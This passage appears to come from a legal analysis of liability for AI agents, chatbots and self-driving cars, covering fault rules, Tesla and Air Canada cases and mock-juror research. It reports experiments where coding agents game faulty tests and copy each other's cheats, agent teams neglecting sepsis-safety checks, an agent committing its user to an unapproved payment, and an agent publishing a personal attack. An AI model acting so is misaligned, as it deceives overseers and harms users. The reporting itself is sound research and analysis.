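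Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", the claimant would have to show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. He suggests several ways to define this:

- The behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person had done it.
- It violated a clear expectation of safety held by users or the public.
- It went against the developer's own specific intentions for the model.

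A claimant who showed this could take the case to a jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could find the developer careless but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care. In both versions, the claimant must still prove the injury and that the model caused it. The doctrine is closely related to *res ipsa loquitur*.

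The heart patient's family might succeed under the second definition, since most people expect hospital software not to rank a critical patient below routine ones. If the patients' needs were close enough for surgeons to disagree about the order, the ranking would not be a clear malfunction. Ramakrishnan designed the doctrine for claims against developers, so it would help the family less against the hospital.

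He accepts that the doctrine brings negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice, but a developer can still win by showing that it was careful. He considers this especially important for very large harms. Strict liability would ruin a company facing damages far beyond its assets however careful it had been, whereas negligence gives the company a reason to take precautions, because they give it a chance of surviving.

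How much that difference matters depends on how often careful developers' models malfunction. Suppose two developers each handle a billion conversations. The careful developer's model malfunctions badly once in 10 million conversations, or 100 times in total, and the careless developer's once in a million, or 1,000 times. Ten of every eleven malfunctions come from the careless developer, so a jury that infers carelessness from a malfunction will usually be right. But the careful developer could still face 100 jury trials, and under the stronger version it would have to prove its care in every one. The milder version is safer, as long as the jury hears how rare the malfunction was and what testing the developer did.

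### How agents behave in teams

The examples so far have involved a single agent, but companies increasingly use teams of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test.

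Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. When agents of this kind worked in teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid compares this to a long-established finding in psychology that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. A manager whose sales staff have copied a colleague's successful trick would recognise the pattern, but not how quickly it spread among the agents.

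Other results are harder to predict from experience with people. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated too. A manager might expect staff who saw a colleague's trick fail to decide it was not worth trying. Vaid suggests this may be because the rejected code still showed the agents a way to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

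Cheating also rose sharply when one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had neither the sentence nor any earlier work to look at. Most employees would probably read that sentence as a description of office procedure, not as permission to break a rule in the same instructions.

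The habit also depended on the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. A company can remove most of a bad habit by starting a new conversation, which it cannot do with human staff.

Vaid had no human comparison group, so these contrasts with people are matters of judgment. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

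*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting closer to Abungu's hospital. Agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

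In some runs a single agent handled the whole task, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues found that these differences in behaviour explained much of the gap.

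People, like AI agents, may leave a task undone when everyone shares responsibility for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Anyone who has run a hospital ward knows about the problem, but a manager would be less likely to predict which remedies work. Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager agent write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety, with power to change any part of the program.

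How well a model behaved when working alone also did little to predict how it would behave in a team. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between solo and team behaviour of the five models on one task and the smallest on another. A deployer who tests one agent and then installs nine has not tested the system it is using. All five models came from Anthropic, so the size of the gap for other companies' models is unknown.

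### When a published finding counts

Juries judge foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. A company whose coding agents copied each other's cheats in 2024 could fairly say it was surprised. Vaid's results appeared in November 2026, and a company that runs large teams of coding agents will find it much harder to claim surprise at cheating after that date.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about fraud. Researchers have already seen advanced models deceive people in tests, so he considers it readily foreseeable that a deployed model might do so. He draws a comparison with *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit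 fraud. A deployer can likewise learn about an AI agent's past behaviour from published tests, even if it has only just installed the agent.

Research can also make precautions cheaper by showing which ones work. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. A company that knew this but neither posted warnings nor checked what its system was accepting would struggle to justify its inaction, because both precautions cost little.

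A software company with hundreds of agents should probably follow research on AI agents, but a small hospital that buys a finished scheduling product can reasonably rely on its supplier instead, provided it asks how the product was tested and acts on the answer. The supplier has less excuse for not following the research. A&O Shearman reports that under the Legal Statement, software updates could support a finding that an application's developer owes a duty of care, so a supplier that still sends updates may also have to respond to new findings from research.

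A published finding is notice that a kind of failure can happen. It does not show how likely the failure was in the defendant's system, or that it happened in this case. The programming tasks in Vaid's study are quite different from hospital scheduling, and a hospital whose agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 could point out that this model never cheated in the study. The hospital's argument would be stronger if it had tested its own team of agents. The foreseeability rule therefore still applies, but the court needs new facts to apply it, including what researchers had published, what the supplier had disclosed and what the deployer had tested by the date of the harm.

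A developer that investigates its models and publishes a failure gives later claimants evidence that the failure was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may therefore discourage companies from looking for risks and disclosing them. The "should have known" standard removes some of the incentive to avoid looking, because a company gains nothing by skipping a test that any careful competitor would have run. The standard is less effective for failures that only an unusually thorough company would have found. For those, Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate.

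## Dividing fault between the victim, the user and the company

A deployer that should have foreseen a harm can still argue that someone else was also careless. For example, the victim may have ignored a warning, or the user may have given the AI agent a foolish instruction. A jury then assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the law uses those percentages to calculate damages. Under some rules, a single percentage point of fault can leave the victim with no damages.

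### One $100,000 loss under different rules

Suppose the victim of an accident loses $100,000, and the victim, the user of an AI agent and the company that deployed the agent were all careless. The court first needs a rule for the victim's share of the fault.

Until the mid-twentieth century, most American states applied strict contributory negligence, under which a victim who had been careless at all recovered nothing. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a preliminary paper on self-driving cars and accident law, lists Alabama, Maryland and Virginia among the few states that still do. California, New York and a handful of others use pure comparative negligence, which only reduces compensation by the victim's percentage of fault. Most states make the same reduction but deny compensation entirely to a victim whose share of fault reaches a cut-off of about half. The table uses a 50% bar, under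 which a victim who is exactly half at fault gets nothing. Some states with a cut-off bar only victims who are more than half at fault.

| Victim's share of the fault | Strict contributory negligence | Pure comparative negligence | Comparative negligence with a 50% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $0 | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
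| 70% | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |

English courts also reduce the damages to reflect the victim's share, without a fixed cut-off.

After reducing the damages for the victim's own fault, the court needs a rule for who pays the rest. Suppose the victim lost $100,000 and the jury puts 20% of the fault on the victim, 60% on the user and 20% on the company. Under comparative negligence, the victim is entitled to $80,000. Under proportionate liability, the user owes $60,000 and the company owes $20,000, so if the user has no money, the victim collects only $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $80,000 from the company, which then has to try to recover the user's share from the user. Even a company with 1% of the fault could have to pay nearly all the damages. Some states compromise by making a defendant pay the other defendants' shares only if its own share of the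 fault passes a threshold, such as half.

This second choice matters a lot for AI agents because the user is often a private person who could not pay a large damages award, while the company usually could.

### What the rules assume

All these rules assume that the parties can watch each other and adjust. A driver slows down for a pedestrian who is looking at a phone, and a pedestrian waits for a driver who doesn't seem to be slowing. If one of them fails to adjust, it seems fair to make that person bear part of the loss.

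Economists add that a good rule gives everyone a reason to be careful. In the standard model, which Talley sets out, an encounter between a driver and a pedestrian has this cost:

Expected cost = p × H + cost of the driver's care + cost of the pedestrian's care

In the model, the chance of an accident falls as either the driver or the pedestrian takes more care. Pedestrians would take no care if drivers paid for every accident regardless of what the pedestrian did, and drivers would take none if they never paid. Under a negligence rule, the driver takes just enough care to avoid liability, and the pedestrian, who bears the harm from any accident that still happens, has a reason to be careful too. The model exaggerates, since real pedestrians want to avoid injury even if they would be compensated, but it explains why courts consider the care taken by both parties.

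A self-driving car doesn't fit the model well, because the manufacturer makes most decisions about care long before the car meets the pedestrian. Talley therefore thinks courts should judge the car's design rather than how carefully it drove, which is the opposite of the computer driver approach. Under either approach, the court still has to judge the pedestrian's conduct.

### The pedestrian who expects the car to stop

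In a hypothetical case, a man steps in front of a robotaxi because robotaxis have always stopped for him. This one fails to recognise him in time, and he suffers a $100,000 injury. Talley expected people to become less careful around cars they trust to yield, and asked whether the law should tolerate this carelessness.

In his model, driving software handles some situations perfectly and contributes nothing to safety in the others. When the software can handle the situation, a pedestrian's caution is wasted because the car would have stopped anyway. When it can't, the pedestrian's caution is the only protection, so pedestrians should take more care than they would near a human driver, who would at least try to brake. The law might therefore need to require either more or less care from pedestrians than it does now.

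The man in the road can't tell whether the software can cope. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting for the car to pass would take ten cents' worth of his time, and that stepping out when the software can't cope carries a 1 in 100 chance of the injury, or an expected loss of $1,000. If the software fails to cope at one crossing in 1,000, his expected loss from stepping out is a dollar, so he ought to wait. If it fails at one in 100,000, his expected loss is one cent, so waiting isn't worth the time. Whether he was careless therefore depends on a failure rate that he doesn't know and the company might.

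The calculation also leaves out other people. If a robotaxi brakes hard for him, another vehicle may hit it from behind, and a court could reasonably expect him to consider that risk.

Comparative negligence can handle this case if the court hears some new facts, such as whether the victim could see that the car was driving itself and what the company had told the public about how its cars behave. A company that advertised that its cars always stop would have a weak argument for blaming him for believing it. The strict rule works much less well, because he would recover nothing if the jury thought him even slightly careless.

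The pedestrian might recover more with a product liability claim. In 2019 Talley listed Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina among the states that did not apply their usual rules on the victim's fault to such claims. In such a state he could recover the full $100,000, and in the model other pedestrians would then have too little reason to be careful.

Early self-driving cars were recognisable by the spinning sensor on the roof. As manufacturers build sensors into the bodywork, pedestrians may be unable to tell which cars drive themselves and have to choose one level of caution for all traffic. Talley finds that the right level would then differ from today's, even when a human turns out to be driving.

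### The driver who gets control too late

A car is steering itself at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when an alarm tells the driver to take over. A stalled truck is 60 metres ahead, two seconds away at that speed. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 45 metres and he has 15 metres left for braking. Braking at 8 m/s², he still hits the truck at about 26 metres per second. To stop in time, he would have needed the alarm when the truck was about 3.4 seconds away.

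Even that assumes he understands at once why the alarm is sounding. After a period of automated driving, a driver can take 15 seconds or more to resume watching the road normally, and in 15 seconds this car covers 450 m. The assumption that he could watch the machine and adjust is false in his case. A jury might still blame him because he was holding the wheel when the car hit the truck. Madeleine Elish, who studies automation, has called this position the "moral crumple zone".

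Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose state statutes to deal with this. They divide driving into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and add rules for when responsibility passes from the software to the person. Their draft legislation, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), specifies a part of the handover during which the human driver cannot be at fault as a matter of law, so a judge would apply the rule without asking the jury. Outside that period, the driver's conduct would count toward fault as usual.

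They worry that without clear limits, companies could use the complexity of shared driving as an excuse in almost every case. The protected period would help most in a state with strict contributory negligence, where a finding that the driver in the example was 1% at fault would end his claim against the manufacturer for his own injuries.

Choosing the length of the period is difficult. A two-second period would excuse the driver who hit the truck, but not one who gets five seconds' warning and spends four of them working out what is wrong. A thirty-second period would excuse a driver who understood the alarm and carried on texting. Any number a legislature picks would be an assumption about how fast people recover their attention, which researchers could check against recorded handovers.

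A protected period also does little to help a driver who had to supervise the car throughout, since that driver may have been careless well before any alarm. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman explains that Level 2 systems control both speed and steering, and that their safety depends on whether the driver can step in effectively when needed. He thinks stepping in is harder than it sounds, partly because manufacturers can gain by letting buyers confuse such a system with a driverless one. Drivers who believe the car can drive itself tend to stop watching it.

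### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a federal jury had to divide the fault for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

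The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's compensatory damages were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had already settled.

The $42.6 million in compensatory damages is Tesla's 33% of a total loss of about $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla doesn't owe McGee's share. Under joint and several liability, the estate and Angulo could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla, usually less whatever McGee had paid to settle. The punitive damages aren't divided this way, because they punish Tesla for its own conduct.

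Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked the court to throw the verdict out. It objects to a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. If it stands, they want the punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory award, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026,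 and no ruling had appeared by early December.

Juries don't explain the percentages of fault they assign, so the split is a poor guide to what another jury would do. The jurors did, however, reject the idea that a driver's inattention relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility. People who supervise a machine that usually works can be expected to stop paying attention at times, and a manufacturer that relies on their supervision can be careless if it doesn't plan for those lapses.

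### The user who knew better than the machine

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement gives the example of someone who follows an AI route planner into a danger they already knew about. A courier might know that a ford is impassable after heavy rain, drive into it because his planner sends him that way, and lose a van and its cargo worth $100,000.

The ordinary assumption holds here because he could watch the machine, had better information than it did, and was free to turn round. If a court found him 60% at fault, he would recover $40,000 in England or California and nothing in Texas or Virginia.

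The case would be closer if the planner had displayed a message saying that the ford had reopened an hour earlier. The courier might then have had good reason to trust the planner over his own memory. Courts face a similar question when a customer relies on a chatbot's answer without checking it.

### Sorting cases by control, reliance and departure from the task

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) offers a more general way to divide fault between users and companies. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan together, and borrows legal tests from relationships in which one person acts for or advises another. A court would identify the step that caused the harm and ask what the person and the AI agent were each doing at that point.

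| At the harmful step | What the court asks | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls every move and the AI is only a tool | Was the tool defective, or sold without a proper warning? | The user, unless the answer is yes |
| The person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Did the person control or knowingly approve the means? | The company if not, the user at least partly if so |
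| The agent gives advice and the person acts on it | Could the person have checked the advice? | The user if so, the company if it hid the uncertainty |
| The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Does anything in the log connect the user's goal to this step? | The company if not |

The second row covers a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's analysis, the sponsorship was a means to the goal the man had set, but he never approved it. A company that let its agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation could be liable. If the man had knowingly given the agent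 full authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

*Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, belongs in the third row. The lawyers could have looked the decisions up, and they kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Yao would shift some of the fault to the developer if the software had presented the decisions as database search results, with no source or warning.

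For the last row, Yao draws on lawsuits over companion chatbots and imagines a chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, though the user never asked it to. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's business to pursue one's own. In Yao's analysis, the user has no responsibility for where the conversation went, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

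One incident can fit several rows. A software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the project and blog about its work, and those instructions fit the second row. The attack looks more like the last row, and the agent then published it without anyone's review. Yao would have the court classify each stage separately.

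All this depends on a complete log of instructions, messages, actions and approvals. Yao would require developers or deployers to keep one and would let a court draw conclusions against a company whose log is missing or selective. Companies would also have to build agents that ask before taking any risky step, disclose how uncertain their advice is, and periodically check that they are still doing what the user wanted.

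The comparison with human relationships is weakest in the last row. A frolic normally frees the employer and leaves the employee to pay, but here the employee is software, which can't pay. The company that runs an agent looks more like an employer than its customer does, so it could try to use the same doctrine to escape liability. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for the design, but that liability has to come from product liability law, and not every court treats software as a product. California's AB 316 blocks the simplest version of the excuse by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading, as a defence by itself, that the system acted autonomously.

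Another problem is that, under the second row, a user who pays less attention to the agent's methods may get less of the blame. Yao partly deals with this by counting it against users if they knowingly gave the agent broad authority. The framework also doesn't produce percentages. A jury could use it to find both the man who went to Davos and the company at fault, but would still have to choose between 20% and 60%.

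### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

When people divide fault between the victim, the user and the company, some want to give part of the blame to the AI itself. Real verdict forms have no line for the AI, so court verdicts don't show who receives that blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to find out, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

They recruited 199 American adults online to act as mock jurors. Each participant learned a simplified legal test of fault, then judged two of these four cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

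- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan, together with a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for strangers, and the author lost his book deal.
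- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner told an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and they divided the fault once more while an on-screen calculator showed who would owe what.

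Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Participants did so in nearly 40% of the judgments on the leaked manuscript and the data loss, where the company had helped cause the harm. The figures were about 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where the company had not helped cause the harm. Some treated the AI as a separate wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the files and thought the company deserved no separate blame. Others gave it a smaller share because they thought the company should have taught it better. Participants' answers had little to do with how much of a mind they attributed to the AI systems they used themselves.

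The judgments that matter for the second phase are the 97 that blamed the AI. If the company should answer for its system, it should take over all of the AI's share of the fault. In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), part of that share went instead to the victim (23 judgments), the user (31) or both (17). Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage".

The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should take on the AI's whole share of the fault. Participants might instead have scaled up the other three shares in proportion until they totalled 100 again, much as American courts often do when one of several wrongdoers can't pay. Even by that standard, the company received less than its proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Two other judgments were left out because they had put all the fault on the AI, so there was nothing to scale. The lower figure is better evidence of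 a distortion because proportional scaling can't explain it.

### The same verdict in dollars

In the leaked manuscript case, one participant first gave the author 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI removed, the participant gave the author 25%, the company 30% and the editor 45%. The company's share fell even though the participant had learned nothing new about the company's conduct.

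If the editor had no money, the author would collect the amounts shown in the table under comparative negligence and each of the two rules for defendants.

| How the AI's 15 points move | Author / company / editor | Collected under proportionate liability | Collected under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Spread in proportion | 11.8 / 47.1 / 41.2 | $47,100 | $88,200 |
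| As the participant moved them | 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under proportionate liability, the participant's version costs the author $25,000 compared with the first row. He loses $15,000 because his own share rises and $10,000 because the share of an editor who can't pay rises. Joint and several liability protects him only against the $10,000 loss.

The difference is larger under a rule that makes a defendant pay the other defendants' shares only if its own share is at least 51%. The company would then owe $90,000 in the first row and $30,000 in the last.

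The law has a way to prevent this when the wrongdoer is an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became liable for the whole award. No similar rule automatically adds an AI's share to the company's.

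### The proposed remedy

Nguyen and colleagues want legislatures to apply joint and several liability to anyone whose careless deployment or use of generative AI helps cause a harm that can't be divided. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability, already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers AI products released from 9 December 2026, also lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies.

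Jurors might abuse a rule with a sudden cut-off by assigning a rich company a small share of fault so that the victim gets paid. To test for this, the third phase taught two-thirds of the participants a cut-off rule, such as joint and several liability or strict contributory negligence, and taught the rest only rules without a cut-off. Among those who learned a cut-off rule, the fault crossed the cut-off in 10 of 258 judgments, nine times in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, it crossed the same cut-offs in 3 of 131 judgments.

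A few of the changes look deliberate. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar, and gave almost the same explanation as before, word for word. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, citing an assumption about the company's promises that was nowhere in the case. None of the participants who explained a change mentioned the money.

The evidence is fairly reassuring about the rule that Nguyen and colleagues propose. Participants who learned about joint and several liability had initially assigned the company no fault in 58 of their 68 judgments, and they later assigned it some fault in only two of those. The evidence on the 51% threshold is much less conclusive, since the results are consistent with anything from a slight fall in verdicts that favour the victim to a rise of 15 percentage points.

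Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has no effect when the AI's share goes only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. A rule that adds the AI's share to the company's, as in *Spencer*, would cover those cases, but only if the verdict form required jurors to state that share. The remedy could also be hard on a small company that was slightly careless and had a reckless, penniless user. Nguyen and colleagues accept this result because they expect companies to respond by preventing more harm and buying insurance.

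### How far to trust the experiment

Earlier experiments on blame disagreed. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. A year later, Matija Franklin and colleagues, including Awad, found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Both studies concerned driving and predate today's AI agents. Neither study then removed the machine from the list of parties to blame to see who would receive its share.

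Research on real juries gives some reason to expect that jurors might assign part of the fault to victims. Valerie Hans studied civil juries in cases against businesses and found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of the people who said they had been injured.

The 2026 mock jurors differed from a real jury in several ways. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier online studies. They read one paragraph about each case, with a list of short statements about who could have prevented what, and never heard a witness or a lawyer. They also decided alone, so no fellow juror could ask, for example, why one participant cut the company's share from 40% to 30%.

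The second phase also had no comparison group. Everyone who divided the fault again did so after the AI was removed from the list, so some of the change may come from people who would have changed their minds anyway. A stronger experiment would ask some participants to divide the fault again with the AI still on the list. It would ask others to do so after a human employee was removed, to test whether blame shifts to others more easily from a machine than from a person.

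## Deciding whether someone could rely on what an AI agent said or agreed to

When a chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the company may argue that the customer should not have believed it. If the chatbot misstated a fact, such as the deadline for a refund, the court asks whether the customer reasonably believed the statement and lost money as a result. If the chatbot promised something, such as a discount, the court asks instead whether the promise binds the company.

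The rules on when someone can rely on what an agent said or agreed to developed around human staff serving customers in person or by telephone. They assume that these employees usually know the company's policies, admit when they are unsure, and avoid making overly generous deals because they fear dismissal, so customers are usually right to trust them. A chatbot may misread a policy even when it has the full text, or guess when a clerk would ask a colleague, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.

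### The bereavement fare

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price return flights and applied for the reduced rate within a week. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

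The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused him a loss. The airline owed a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and its own web page showed that the statement was wrong.

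Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". In its view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been weak even if the information had come from an employee, because companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

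The tribunal found Air Canada careless on little evidence. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was or how anyone had tested it. In effect, the tribunal inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's silence. An airline that could show careful testing and quick corrections would have a better defence.

Air Canada's best argument against reliance was that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The link may even have made the answer more convincing, since people usually expect a linked page to support the sentence that links to it.

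An employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. The tribunal accepted that figure and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The ticket prices the tribunal used give damages of C$670.88, but it made two C$10 mistakes in the airline's favour, one in adding up what Moffatt had paid and the other in working out one of the reduced fares.

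The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves a contractual defence open, since Air Canada lost its argument based on the terms of its tariff because it never produced them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a private law mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The result is still persuasive. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought the tribunal clearly considered the airline better placed than its customers to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and this would be just as true in a higher court.

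### When the chatbot's words count as the company's

If an AI agent made a false statement, an English court would first have to decide whose statement it was. A claim for misrepresentation needs a false statement by the other party, as Young explains in the New Law Journal, and a chatbot is not a legal person. The law firm Enyo Law notes that no English authority yet settles whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf.

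The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement suggests that courts are likely to hold a company liable in some cases. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company could be liable if it holds a chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or if it represents, expressly or by implication, that the chatbot's statements are true. A business that puts a chatbot on its own website is probably holding it out in this way. Someone who merely passes on AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its content, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. The developer of the underlying model is also an unlikely defendant because, according to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce doubts that the developer makes any statement to the users of someone else's chatbot.

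Under this approach, Air Canada would be responsible for its chatbot's words, but Moffatt would need better evidence of carelessness. The Taskforce thinks courts should look for careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. A wrong answer doesn't prove that any of those decisions was careless, and the company holds the records that might. A customer who made a contract because of the statement has an easier claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which makes the other party liable unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. An airline without test results for its chatbot would find that hard to prove.

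Whether someone could reasonably rely on a chatbot's answer also depends on the subject. An analysis of chatbots and the duty of care in Counsel magazine suggests that the scope of the duty is probably the hardest part of a negligence claim. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot whether she can safely fly with a heart condition. A check-in clerk would tell her to ask a doctor, and if the clerk gave a confident medical opinion instead, she would have reason to doubt it. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model may answer her as fluently as it would a question about luggage. Customers can reasonably rely on the chatbot about the airline's own rules, but the case for relying on its medical advice is much weaker unless the airline has advertised it for that purpose.

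### Relying on a system known to guess

By late 2026, most people who use chatbots have heard that they make things up. A company might therefore argue that no sensible customer still relies on one. To support that argument, the company would need some idea of how often chatbots are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by an independent firm, measures something close to a clerk's willingness to admit ignorance. It asks factual questions about subjects including business, law and health, and calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

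Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give a fully correct answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

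The share of the model's answers that are wrong depends on how many questions it can answer correctly, so the last figure doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The table compares a hard quiz with routine customer questions, on the assumption that the model declines to answer whenever it neither knows the answer nor guesses.

| Invented set of 1,000 questions | Answered correctly | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Chance that an answer is wrong |
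|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quiz | 600 | 4% | 16 | 2.6% |
| Hard quiz | 600 | 59% | 236 | 28% |
| Customer questions | 980 | 4% | 0.8 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| Customer questions | 980 | 59% | 11.8 | about 1 in 84 |

The real test is closer to the hard quiz, since the best accuracy score is 68% and the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. It also tests recall, whereas a shop's chatbot can usually look up the shop's policies. The chatbot may still misread a policy, but this test wasn't designed to measure that kind of error.

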